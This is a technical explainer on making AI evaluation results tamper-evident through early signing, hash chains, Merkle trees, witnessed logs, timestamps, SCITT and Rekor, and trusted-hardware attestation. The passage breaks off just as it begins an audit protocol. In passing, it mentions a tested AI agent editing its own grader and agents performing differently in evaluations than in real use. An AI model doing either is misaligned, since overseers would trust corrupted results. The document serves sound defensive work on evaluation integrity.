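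The SolarWinds attack of 2020 used a gap of this kind. The attackers altered the software while SolarWinds was building it, and the company's normal process then signed the result, so they didn't need the signing key. The Coalition for Secure AI nonetheless mentions the attack as a warning about leaked signing keys.

Some evaluation tools leave results unsigned until after the run ends. *Verifiable Evaluation*, a guide to the open-source testing tool insidellms, tells users to finish a run, then enter one command to create the files to be signed from the run's folder and another to sign them. If a run of 500 prompts takes an hour, the first result is unprotected for about an hour, and longer if the user doesn't enter the commands right away. If someone edits the results in the folder before then, the edited results get a valid signature.

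According to Help Net Security's *Chainloop* (2026), Chainloop, an open-source tool that collects evidence about software builds, checks each build against a set of rules and writes the results into the record before signing it. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on a dashboard that someone can edit later. An insider could still interfere before the check, but would have less time and fewer programs to tamper with.

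An evaluator can narrow the gap in the same way by having the first program that receives the model's replies sign each one in full as it arrives, before any other code extracts the score. If someone then changes a score during extraction, the record will contain, for example, a signed reply that ends in 6.4 next to a score of 7.1. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a similar approach for AI models, with one signature right after training and another at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. For an evaluation, the second signature would cover the published total.

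Early signing, like operating-system logging, protects only what the machine produced before an attacker took control. An insider who runs the machine from the start can change the model's reply before the first program signs it. One defense is to create the key and run the signing program inside protected hardware that the operator can't read or alter.

### Constant-size evidence structures

The one detailed set of measurements suggests that signing every item separately adds little overhead. It comes from *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026), first posted in November 2025, which describes a compact signed record for fields such as medicine and finance, where regulators may inspect an AI decision years later. Every record is the same size, so storage needs are predictable and outsiders can't learn anything from a record's length. If sizes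 varied, a long record might reveal that a patient had a scan.

The design starts with an event E, such as one model call. A fixed number of encoding rules, φ₀ to φₖ₋₁, each pick out one aspect of the event and write it as bytes. In the grant example, one rule might pick out the proposal and another the score. The program hashes each result separately, so that field i is fᵢ = H(φᵢ(E)), and then signs all the hashes together. Kao reports that 8 to 12 fields often suffice in practice. With 12 hashes of 32 bytes and a typical 64-byte signature, a record is 448 bytes.

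The program can also chain the records. It starts from a string of zeros, hashes that string with the first row of hashes, hashes the result with the second row, and so on. The last value therefore depends on every record.

Kao sets out to prove three security properties:

- Evidence binding means that one signed record cannot pass as evidence for two different events. The record made for the 6.4 will not fit an otherwise identical event with a 7.1.
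- Tamper detection means that an attacker cannot produce valid evidence for an event that the signer never processed, even after seeing signatures on many events of the attacker's choice.
- Non-equivocation means that two different sequences of records cannot end in the same chain value.

The proofs rely on the standard assumptions that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash or forge a signature without the key. The encoding rules must also capture every difference between two events. If they omit the rubric, for example, two evaluations that differ only in their rubric would produce the same evidence.

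The definition of tamper detection counts a record as forged only if the signer never processed the event. It therefore does not cover an insider who submits the 7.1 to the signer and gets a genuine signature. The proofs also assume that the key stays secret, and Kao's paper does not cover key management.

The name "non-equivocation" is too strong for this property. In computer security, to equivocate usually means to show different versions of a log to different people, and an operator could still do that here. The two versions would end in different chain values, but somebody would have to compare them to notice.

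The proof of this property has a small gap when the two sequences differ in length. Someone who knew an input whose hash was all zeros might be able to add a record at the start of a chain without changing its final value. Nobody knows such an input for the hash functions in common use, and a sequence number in every record prevents the attack even if someone finds one.

The design hashes each field separately, so a field that contains only the score is easy to guess, as described above. Kao warns that poor encoding rules can undermine privacy but leaves the choice of rules to the designer. Adding a random salt to the event and including it in the score's encoding would solve the problem.

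The measurements come from a prototype in the Rust programming language, which ran on a 16-core server with up to a million made-up events.

| Task | Events per second | Average time per event |
|---|---|---|
| Create and sign, one core | 35,000 | 28.4 microseconds |
| Create and sign, 16 cores | 280,000 | 5.7 microseconds |
| Verify, 16 threads | 250,000 | 6.1 microseconds |
| Verify, graphics card | 400,000 | 2.5 microseconds |

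At the single-core speed, signing 1,000 grant evaluations would take about 0.03 seconds, far less than a language model needs to read a single proposal. The exact figures are uncertain because Kao doesn't name the processor or give the number of fields in the test, and describes the gain from 16 cores as nearly linear although it is only eightfold. But even if signing took a hundred times longer, that wouldn't be a reason to wait until the end of a run. A hardware security module or an online signing service would add delays that this test didn't measure.

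Anyone who wants to build on the design should also know that Kao's employer, Codebat Technologies, has applied for patents on some implementation details.

### Standards for signing models and their test results

An evaluator who signs results in a private format has to explain that format to every auditor. Shared formats exist for software and, since 2025, for AI models.

The most general one is the in-toto statement, which comes from a project for recording how people build software. A statement has a subject, identified by its hash, and a "predicate", which contains whatever the signer claims about the subject. A label gives the predicate's type so that programs can parse it. For the safety test, the subject could be the hash of the tested model, and the predicate could contain the result (12 failures in 500) and the hashes of the prompts and the grader.

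in-toto maintains a set of approved predicate types for common uses. Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates* lists them as of June 2026. One is for test results, but none is specifically for AI evaluations. The test-result type serves to report tests in software supply chains, according to Xygeni's *Attestation Format*. It is built around tests that pass or fail, so the safety test would fit into it more easily than a 6.4 with three paragraphs of reasons. Evaluators may also define a type of their own.

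The main format for signing AI models is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature covers a list of all the model's files and their hashes. The list is an in-toto statement. A signer can use Sigstore, a company's own certificates or a bare key, and version 1.1 of the software added support for hardware keys. NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue this way since March 2025.

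These signatures cover the model's files but not its test scores, which usually appear in a model card, a document that describes the model. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) points out that readers have to trust such claims because nothing prevents a publisher from lying. Signing the scores would at least identify who made the claim.

When Google and its partners released the first stable version of the format in April 2025, they listed evaluation results among the information they hoped to protect. The Coalition for Secure AI then described a suitable claim, in which a named signer attests that a model got a certain score on a certain benchmark.

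As of July 2026, this was still a plan. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, said signed evaluation scores should come with version 2. The current format allows only one predicate per file, so a model with many claims would need dozens of extra files. The working group's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) therefore proposes a single file with one claim per line, and Ralph Bean of Red Hat has written code for such a file.

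Maruseac mentioned one drawback of this layout: somebody could delete a line. This is a serious weakness for evaluation results, because a developer whose model failed the safety test could remove the line with the 2.4% and keep the lines with better results, and every remaining signature would still pass. The working group was still discussing the format at the time.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) describes a related standard for AI agents, which the Linux Foundation took over in August 2026. TRACE defines a hardware-backed record of the software an agent ran, the policies that applied and the tools it used. Such a record could document the conditions of an agent's test, but it would still need a field for the score.

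A finished standard may not be enough to get people to sign their results. Berke, Kilian and colleagues propose signed records for AI tools that design biological material in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (2026), and they consider the necessary technology mature. They expect bigger problems because no organisation runs the shared system, the burden falls unevenly on researchers, and too few people can review the records. A grant agency that needed someone outside the agency to check 1,000 signatures would soon face that shortage of reviewers.

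## Logging records so that deletion and rewriting show

Signing each record separately does not stop an insider from deleting or replacing records. In the safety test, an insider can delete the signed records of three failed prompts, and the signatures on the other 497 will still pass. Sequence numbers would show a gap, but an insider who can use the key can renumber the remaining records and sign them again. That insider can also sign a second record for proposal P-417, with a score of 7.1, and discard the one with 6.4. A log can expose both attacks because it links the records, so removing or replacing one changes a value that other people may already have seen.

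### Hash chains

Linked hashes began as a way to date documents. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted to stop anyone from giving a document a false date, even with the help of the service that issues the dates. One of their methods chains the hashes of the submitted documents in order, as Kao's constant-size records do. With rᵢ as the hash of signed record number i, and h₀ as the string of zeros at the start, each value in the chain is

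hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where H is the hash function.

Suppose P-417's record is number 418 of 1,000. If an insider changes its score to 7.1, h₄₁₈ changes, and so does every later value up to h₁₀₀₀. Deleting or moving the record has the same effect. An auditor who wrote down h₁₀₀₀ on the day of the evaluation and recomputes the chain a year later will get a different value.

Without that earlier copy, the chain proves very little. An insider who holds all the records can recompute the last 583 values in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will look valid. Haber and Stornetta's scheme therefore needs certain hash values to stay reliably available to anyone checking the records. Surety, a company that has used their ideas since 1995, has printed its current hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020).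 Someone who wanted to rewrite Surety's records undetected would also have to replace old copies of the newspaper in libraries.

An insider can also delete records from the end of a chain. If three of the 12 failures in the safety test fall among the last ten prompts, deleting those ten records leaves nine failures in 490, or 1.8%. The shortened chain ends in h₄₉₀ and is still valid. An auditor who knows that the test has 500 prompts will notice, but a log of all the evaluations that a company runs in a year has no expected length. An insider can delete any record added after the latest outside copy this way, so the operator needs to send copies out often.

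### Keys that change after every record

Suppose the agency sends out a copy once a day, and an attacker breaks into the logging machine in the afternoon, just before it saves record 600. The attacker finds the signing key and can rewrite the whole morning. Bellare and Yee described a defense in 1997, and Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, published a cheap method that also hides the earlier entries from the attacker. The basic procedure is as follows:

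1. Before the run, the agency gives a starting key, K₁, to the logging machine and to an auditor.
2. The machine uses K₁ to compute an authentication code for record 1. The code is a hash of the record and the key together, so nobody can make it without the key.
3. The machine computes the next key, K₂ = H(K₁), and erases K₁.
4. It repeats the last two steps for every record.

An attacker who breaks in just before record 600 is written finds only K₆₀₀. The attacker can easily compute K₆₀₁ from it, but would have to run the hash function backwards to get K₅₉₉. The auditor, who still has K₁, can compute every key and check every code.

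This attacker can still delete records 550 to 599 so that the log ends at record 549. Requiring a closing entry exposes the deletion, because the attacker would need K₅₅₀ to write one after record 549. The auditor then has to treat any log without a closing entry as suspect, even though a power failure would also leave a log without one.

The auditor could also use K₁ to forge the entire log. Later versions of the method use public-key signatures, which let people check the records without being able to make them. Evolving keys protect the morning's records against a burglar or an employee who gains access in the afternoon. But no version works against an operator who set up the machine planning to cheat, since nobody outside can tell whether the machine erased K₁ or someone copied it first.

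### Merkle trees

The log still depends on outside copies to expose tampering by its operator, and a chain makes those copies awkward to use. To check the first of 1,000 records against h₁₀₀₀, an applicant needs the hashes of the other 999. A Merkle tree reduces this to ten by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log on such a tree because existing cryptographic methods were too slow. Their version handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits per second, so it could have logged 1,000 grant records in under a second.

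A toy hash function lets readers work through a tree of eight records by hand. It combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. The second row from the bottom shows the hashes of the eight records. Record 6 contains P-417's score of 6.4.

```
Root                             56
                     19                      57
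               51          38          73          34
Record hash 12    45    83    27    52    31    74    16
Record      1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8
```

For the first pair, 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, so the hash above it is 51. The agency signs the root, 56, together with the number of records, and gives both to the applicant.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. For record 6 it consists of three hashes: 52, 34 and 19. The applicant knows that record 6 has the hash 31 and does the following:

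1. Combine 52 and 31: 3 × 52 + 7 × 31 = 373, which gives 73.
2. Combine 73 and 34: 3 × 73 + 7 × 34 = 457, which gives 57.
3. Combine 19 and 57: 3 × 19 + 7 × 57 = 456, which gives 56, the signed root.

If an insider changes the score to 7.1, the record's hash becomes 88 and the same steps give 72, 54 and 35, so the root no longer matches. The applicant learns nothing about the other seven proposals except a few hashes.

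A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Say an auditor saved the root, 68, when the log held six records. That root combined 19, which covers the first four records, with 73, which covers the fifth and sixth. The log now has eight records and the root 56, and the operator sends the auditor 19, 73 and, for the two new records, 34. The auditor combines 19 and 73 and gets the old root, 68. Then the auditor combines 73 and 34 into 57, and 19 and 57 into 56, the new root. Both roots are built from the same 19 and 73, so the first six records haven't changed. If someone had altered record 3 in the meantime, the 19 would be a different number and the auditor wouldn't get the old root.

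The toy function has only 100 possible results, so anyone can find an altered record with the same hash. Real logs typically use SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long. They also hash records slightly differently from pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a record.

Each extra hash in a proof doubles the size of the tree it can cover, so 10 hashes are enough for 1,024 records and 20 are enough for 1,048,576.

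| Records in the log | Hashes to check the first record in a chain | Hashes to check a record in a tree, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 (320 bytes) |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 20 (640 bytes) |

Some proofs are shorter because the record lies in a small, unfinished branch of the tree. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a proof for a tree of 20 entries needs only three hashes. Its example of a consistency proof, for a log that grew from 20 entries to 104, needs six hashes.

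The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) is the current specification. Anyone who holds a log's signed promise to include a certificate can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log's operator can't supply one, that failure is evidence against the log. An applicant with a signed root and an inclusion proof for the 6.4 is in the same position. If the agency deletes the record, it can't prove that its new root is consistent with the one the applicant holds.

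The second attack, in which a key holder signs a replacement, is harder to expose. If the agency adds a new record for P-417 with a score of 7.1, the log will contain both records, and an inclusion proof for the 7.1 won't reveal the 6.4. Someone has to read the whole log to find the duplicate. In a paper on verifiable logs, Google explains that every user can check a single entry efficiently, but some checks require downloading all the data, which it expects only a few dedicated auditors to do. An agency that adopts a log without appointing such an auditor remains open to the replacement attack in practice.

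### Two versions of the same log

An operator can also keep two trees. In one, record 6 has a score of 6.4 and the root is 56. In the other, the record's score is 7.1 and the root is 35. The operator signs both roots, then shows the first tree to the applicant and the second to the auditor. Every signature, inclusion proof and consistency proof passes, because each tree is valid on its own. This is called a split view, the equivocation that Kao's chain leaves possible.

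Two different signed roots for the same number of records prove that the operator signed two versions of the log, because the same records in the same order always have the same root. But someone has to have both roots to discover this, and an applicant and an auditor may never be in contact. Publishing the root in a newspaper solves this by showing everyone the same value. Emailing the current root to all 1,000 applicants also works, provided that some of them compare it with the auditor's.

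Independent parties called witnesses routinely compare roots. Each witness stores the last root it approved. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the old root to the new one, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. An honest witness that has signed the root 56 for eight records will never sign 35 for the same eight. Readers reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures.

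Readers can calculate how many witness signatures are enough. If there are n witnesses and readers demand k signatures on each root, two conflicting roots need 2k signatures in total, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both.

| Witnesses (n) | Signatures required (k) | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
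| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Requiring only two of four signatures, as in the first row, is a common mistake. The operator can show one version of the log to two witnesses and another version to the other two, even if every witness is honest. Requiring more signatures prevents this, but the log then stalls more easily when witnesses are offline.

Witnesses see only roots and a few hashes, never the scores, so they can work for a confidential log but can't tell whether a score is right. An operator could still show a reader an old root with genuine witness signatures and hide everything logged later. Witnesses can prevent this by including the date in their signatures, so that readers can reject a root that is too old.

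### Trusted timestamps

A log fixes the order of its records, but the dates in them usually come from the operator's own clock. A time-stamping authority supplies an independent date. Under RFC 3161, the usual standard, the agency sends the authority only a hash, so the authority never sees the record. The authority returns a signed token that contains the hash and the time. One token for a root covers every record below it, so the agency can date 1,000 proposals with a single token.

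The token proves that the record existed by the stated time. If an insider changes the 6.4 a year later, any token they get for the new record will carry the later date. Timestamps also help with keys that expire. If a certificate was valid for ten minutes, a checker needs evidence beyond the signer's word that the signature was made in those ten minutes.

The agency could still have made the record long before it asked for the token. To rule this out, it can include an unpredictable value in the record, such as the root that a public log published that morning. The agency must then have made the record after the log published that root and before the token was issued.

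A timestamp neither prevents nor reveals deletion. A timestamping authority stamps whatever hash it receives, so an insider could get tokens for both a 6.4 and a 7.1 on the day of the evaluation, wait to see which score is more useful, and destroy the other record. The authority will also issue a valid token for a score that someone changed before sending the hash.

Anyone who relies on a token must also trust the authority that issued it. An authority that cooperates with the agency can issue tokens with any date, and so can a thief who steals its key. Haber and Stornetta designed their chain to prevent such back-dating. A back-dated document would have to fit between two entries whose hashes other customers already hold, and the service can't change those customers' copies.

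### Choosing where to keep the log

Write-once storage is the simplest option. It blocks attempts to overwrite or delete a file until a set date, so an administrator who tries to replace the 6.4 gets an error message. Its security depends on the device working correctly, a weakness Crosby and Wallach pointed out in the write-only devices on sale at the time. An applicant also has to trust what the storage company and the agency say about how they configured it. The agency can also run its own log and recruit witnesses, or send hashes to a public log that somebody else runs.

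| | Write-once storage | Private log with witnesses | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Storage fees for the full records | A server and its upkeep, plus the effort of finding witnesses | Often no fee, but the agency depends on the service's availability |
| Who sees what | The agency, and the storage company unless the agency encrypts the records | Witnesses see only roots and a few hashes | Everyone sees the hashes, when they arrived and usually who signed |
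| Who must be trusted | The storage company and whoever controls the settings | Enough of the witnesses to prevent a split view | The log's operator, unless witnesses or readers compare roots |
| Can it restore a deleted record? | Yes | No, if it holds only hashes | No, if it holds only hashes |

The last row is a good reason to combine write-once storage with a log, because a log of hashes can prove that the agency deleted record 418 but can't restore it.

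Public logs can leak information even when they contain only hashes. Outsiders can guess a score from an unsalted hash, and even with a salt they can count the entries and see when each one was added. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* that such metadata could reveal the order in which a company built and signed its products. A competitor who watched an AI developer's log entries might work out when a new model was going through safety tests. Inclusion proofs also show how many records the log held.

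For the grant agency, the best choice is probably a private log with witnesses, plus an hourly entry of the log's current root in a public log. The public would see only 24 entries a day, regardless of the number of proposals. An insider would have less than an hour to swap a record before a root covering it became public, and even less time if the witnesses signed more often.

The safety test needs a different arrangement because the developer, who wants a good result, would run the private log. A customer or regulator has more reason to trust a log that someone else runs. The 500 prompts share one root, so only that root needs a public entry.

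### SCITT and Rekor in 2026

Evaluators no longer have to invent their own formats for this. The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) published its main standards in June 2026. They deal with software, but the architecture accepts statements about anything. It works in four steps:

1. An issuer, for example the grant agency, signs a statement. If the content is confidential or large, the statement can contain only its hash.
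2. A "transparency service", which runs the log, checks the signature and applies its published rules about what it accepts.
3. The service adds the statement to the log.
4. The service returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof that anyone can check offline.

In this architecture, a receipt proves that the issuer made a statement, but not that the statement is accurate. Issuers can choose which statements to register, so Birkholz and colleagues tell readers to reject signed statements that lack a receipt. Runs that never reach any log require other methods. Log entries may not be in the order the issuer signed them, so evaluation records still need sequence numbers.

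The architecture also allows a service to shorten its log. If a thief steals the service's receipt key, the service can roll the log back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. This is a sensible way to recover, but a dishonest operator could invent a theft as an excuse to drop records. Auditors should compare any rollback with the roots that witnesses and record holders saved.

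Most of the remaining documents are close to completion. According to meeting slides from the IETF (2026), a standard for signing a hash in place of the full content came out on July 13. By then the common web interface, described in IETF's *SCITT Reference APIs* (2026), was with the editors who prepare standards for publication. That month the working group was considering whether to disband, take on new work, or only keep a list of uses. Some sample data in the architecture document has syntax errors and fails if copied into a program, but the rules themselves are unaffected.

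Much of the proposed new work concerns AI, particularly the actions of AI agents. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator signs records of the agent's actions, and an independent custodian runs the log. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) defines a similar record and chains the records together. Toraman adds a transparency service because a chain signed only by its owner can't expose split views or records missing from its end. Both are proposals by individuals, and neither is about evaluation scores.

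The closest match to an evaluation record comes from CoEvolution, an EU-funded project on trustworthy AI. It describes each AI model in a set of documents, including a risk report and an assessment report, and aims to sign each document and register it with a transparency service. *RATS CMW* (2026), a draft on recording conversations with agents, has the related aim of helping to detect agents that perform differently in evaluations than in real use.

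In tests at the July meeting, developers registered one signed statement in two independent logs, one of them based on Microsoft's software, and both receipts passed verification. An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on a single log could do the same. The seven groups that took part each also needed a canonical form for their records, and one group lost time because it hashed the written form of an identifier instead of its bytes. One participant proposed a common standard for this step.

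Rekor, the public log of the signing service Sigstore, is already in operation. Sigstore released a redesigned second version in October 2025. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* lists several changes that affect anyone who wants to log evaluation results:

- The log accepts only two kinds of entry, a signature on a hash and a signed attestation, and doesn't store the attestation itself. An evaluation result in the in-toto format would fit the second kind, but the evaluator has to keep the result.
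- The log no longer supplies signed timestamps. Sigstore runs a separate time-stamping service, and users can choose another.
- Sigstore replaces the log with a new one periodically and freezes the old one, so programs shouldn't contain a fixed address. The evaluator should save the inclusion proof with the record, since the log returns one at upload and Sigstore discourages people from computing it later.
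- An upload takes a few seconds because the log processes entries in batches. At three seconds each, 1,000 grant records would take 50 minutes one after another, which is another reason to upload a root.

The first version of Rekor still runs, and Sigstore promises a year's notice before that log stops accepting entries. Sigstore's *rekor-tiles* gives an availability target of 99.5% for the public log, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. An evaluation system therefore needs to queue its entries and retry, and it should send the waiting roots to a witness in the meantime. Agencies that want a private log can run the same software, and the cheaper set-ups keep the log in ordinary files.

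When Sigstore announced the new version, it did not yet support witnesses. The release notes show that version 2.0.1 added this support a month later. An auditor who receives a Rekor proof should still look for signatures from independent witnesses, because the software's support doesn't guarantee that they have signed a particular root.

Some AI companies use Rekor for their software. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that its AICR project signs attestations and records them in the new Rekor v2 log by default. The log could also hold records of evaluation scores, but the model-signing format that would carry a score still lacks a standard field for one. Until it has one, an evaluator can log the hash of a result in any format, as long as the auditor gets the result and a description of the format.

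## Signing inside hardware that the operator cannot read

A log can only expose changes made after a record enters it. An insider who runs the machine can still change a score from 6.4 to 7.1 before the first program signs it, or sign the altered record with the signing key. A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from anyone with access to the machine, including the administrator and the cloud company. This removes most opportunities for such tampering.

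Early TEEs protected a single program and had too little memory for most AI models. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, can protect a whole virtual machine. Some of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models, now have similar protection.

### Attestation step by step

A TEE protects dishonest software as well as it protects honest software, so an outsider needs to know what is running inside. Remote attestation provides this information. IETF's *RFC 9334* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which a trusted component measures the other parts of a system and signs the measurements for somebody else to evaluate. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how this works in a TEE. For a grant evaluation, the steps would be:

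1. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can recognise a signature from a genuine chip.
2. The agency starts the TEE. The chip creates a fresh key that encrypts everything in the TEE's memory, and destroys that key when the TEE stops.
3. The software loads in layers, from the firmware up to the evaluation program. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control. These hashes form the measurement.
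4. The software in the TEE creates a pair of signing keys. The secret key never leaves the TEE's memory.
5. An auditor sends a nonce, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
6. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the TEE's public key and the nonce. This report is the attestation.
7. The auditor checks the chip's signature and certificate, confirms the nonce, and compares the measurement with the reference manifest, the published list of approved hashes.

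If someone adds a line to the evaluation program that raises every score by 0.7, the program's hash changes and the last step fails. The nonce stops the agency from answering with an attestation it saved last week, before it changed the software.

An auditor who arrives a year later can't send a nonce to a TEE that has shut down. The agency therefore has to store the attestation with the records, and the nonce has to come from someone else at the time of the evaluation. A witness could supply it, or the agency could use the root that a public log published that morning.

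### A signing key that the operator never holds

The attestation includes the public key of the trusted execution environment (TEE), so a checker can reject any record signed with a different key. The matching secret key exists only in encrypted memory, so an administrator who copies that memory can't read the key. The program in the TEE runs the model, extracts the 6.4 score and signs the record before anything leaves the TEE.

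Unlike a hardware security module, the program in the TEE should not sign hashes that users send it, and the auditor can confirm that it doesn't by reading its source code. An insider then cannot use the program to sign an altered score of 7.1.

| What the insider tries | What a checker finds |
|---|---|
| Change 6.4 to 7.1 after the record leaves the TEE | The signature fails |
| Sign the altered record with a new key | The key isn't the one in the attestation |
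| Start a TEE with doctored software | The measurement doesn't match the manifest |
| Present an attestation from an earlier session | The nonce is wrong |
| Give the TEE an improved version of the proposal | A valid signature |
| Run the evaluation twice and discard the lower score | A valid signature |
| Switch the TEE off | No record at all |

Both signatures are valid, because the model did produce those scores from those inputs. Exposing either trick requires evidence from outside the TEE, such as the applicant's own copy of the proposal or a count of the runs. The method also assumes that nobody has broken the chip's protection, which researchers have done several times.

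### What the measurement leaves out

A measurement shows that the software is the approved version, but not what that software does. With a reproducible build, the developer publishes the source code and compiles it in a repeatable way, so anyone can read the code, compile it again and get the same file and hash. One honest person who gets a different hash exposes the substitution. For software that doesn't compile repeatably, *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) proposes compiling it inside a TEE, whose attestation ties the finished file to its source. A grant agency can't publish a confidential rubric, so an auditor would have to inspect that part in private.

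Nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the processor's own firmware, because its source is secret. Trask and colleagues accept this because the same company already vouches for the chip's key. A checker can still refuse firmware older than a chosen version. All customers also get the same firmware, so an operator can't load a special version to cheat one applicant.

The measurement does not cover changes made after it is taken. If the TEE accepts remote logins, an administrator can edit the program after it passes attestation. Settings files can cause the same problem. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review that found 28 issues, eight of high severity. In one case, WhatsApp's system loaded settings after the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have made it run malicious code at start-up without changing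 the measurement. An evaluation system that loads its rubric or pass mark after the measurement would have the same flaw.

A TEE does not automatically stop a tested AI agent from editing its grader. The TEE's hashes describe the software as it was loaded, and they stay the same when a running program changes unless something in the TEE measures it again. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its own test software, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt, but that seems too optimistic. The agent and the grader still need separate folders and permissions.

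### Bicakci's design for grant evaluation

Bicakci applies attestation to the grant case in a design with five layers:

1. Outside the TEE, a program hashes the applicant's file, giving H_orig. It strips out hidden text and metadata, hashes the cleaned text, giving H_can, and logs both hashes. It also looks for hidden instructions and lists what it found in a sanitization report.
2. The TEE starts, and the processor measures the runtime software, the model, the rubric and the prompt template. A verifier from outside the agency compares the measurement with the manifest.
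3. Inside the TEE, a program checks the cleaned text against the logged H_can and adds the prompt and rubric. It hashes this combined input, giving H_I, then runs the model and hashes the output, giving H_O.
4. Before anything leaves the TEE, the program collects the evidence and signs it.
5. The signed bundle goes into a tamper-evident log outside the TEE.

The evidence and the signed bundle are

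E = {H_orig, H_can, H_I, H_O, M, A, τ, O}

B = E ‖ Sign_TEE(E)

where M is the measurement, A is the attestation, τ is a timestamp from an independent authority, O is the model's full output, and ‖ means that one item follows the other. For proposal P-417, O contains the 6.4 and the reasons for it. The attestation itself is

A = Sign_CPU(M ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp)

Bicakci lists five checks for anyone who holds the bundle, the manifest and the manufacturer's certificates:

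1. The attestation's signature is valid and leads back to the manufacturer.
2. The measurement matches the manifest.
3. H_O is the hash of O.
4. H_orig is the hash of the file in the agency's submission system.
5. The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and is older than any complaint.

### Testing the guarantee

According to Bicakci, the integrity of the output is "unconditionally guaranteed" as long as the signing key was created and used only inside the TEE. The guarantee is therefore conditional, and the formulas and checks don't enforce the condition.

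None of the five checks covers the signature on the bundle, so a forged bundle can pass them all. Suppose an insider takes P-417's bundle, changes the score in O to 7.1, replaces H_O with the new hash, gets a fresh timestamp and signs everything with a key they made themselves. The first two checks pass because the attestation is untouched, the third because O and H_O changed together, and the fourth because the file is the same. The fifth passes if the applicant hasn't complained yet.

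Adding that check isn't enough, because the formula for A contains no public key. A checker would have no way to distinguish the TEE's key from the insider's. Bicakci does write that the attestation certifies the key, and relies on the bundle's signature when discussing tampering, so these are probably slips in the write-up. But a programmer who followed the formulas literally would build a system that accepts the 7.1. The repaired version is

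A = Sign_CPU(M ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp ‖ public key)

with a sixth check that the bundle's signature fits this public key.

These repairs protect the score as it leaves the TEE. The text going in is less secure because the agency cleans and hashes it outside the TEE. An insider could delete a weak passage from P-417's cleaned text and log the hash of the shortened version. The TEE would check the text against the logged hash and find a match. H_orig would still match the applicant's file, and no check compares that file with the cleaned text. To detect the deletion, an auditor has to run the cleaning program on the original file and check whether the hash of the output matches H_can.

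Bicakci mentions that auditors can make this comparison, but concedes that someone who compromises the outside log could omit text unnoticed. At a grant agency, the suspected insider may well run that log. Moving the cleaning program into the TEE would prevent this, but PDF-reading software is complex and would give a malicious applicant more to attack. The agency should also give each applicant H_orig on the day of submission, so that nobody can later swap the file.

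The sanitization report is supposed to be part of the bundle, but the formula has no term for it. Unless the signature covers the report, the agency could later add a hidden instruction to it and accuse the applicant of cheating.

The reference manifest is a bigger problem because the agency signs it. A transparency log stops the agency from changing the manifest retroactively, but a published hash doesn't reveal what the software does. The agency could approve a program that adds 0.7 to the scores of one university, and every check would pass. Bicakci recognises the conflict of interest and would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a group of organisations to keep the manifest. Whoever keeps it also has to inspect the software behind the hashes.

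Finally, the human panel makes the funding decision and records it separately from the model's output. Bicakci designed it this way so that people remain responsible. An insider could still show the panel a 7.1, unless the program that displays the score verifies the bundle first. An insider could also change the decision after the meeting. To prevent this, the panel's chair could sign the decision together with the hash of the bundle.

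No prototype of this design exists. Bicakci expects the slowdown to depend on the model and the length of the documents, and advises agencies to measure it.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype for the other case, where an AI is being tested. Their design suits a developer who won't share a model's weights and an auditor who won't share the test questions. The design has three protocols.

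The first one, which is optional, prepares the model. A TEE compresses the model by storing its numbers less precisely, and publishes an attestation that links the original's hash to the smaller version's. A developer can then have the smaller version tested and prove where it came from. The two versions may still get different results. In a separate test of three compressed versions of the same model, Schnabl and colleagues counted 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers in 500. Only the first, the most heavily compressed, would pass a limit of 2.0%, though differences this small could easily be chance.

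The audit protocol follows these steps:

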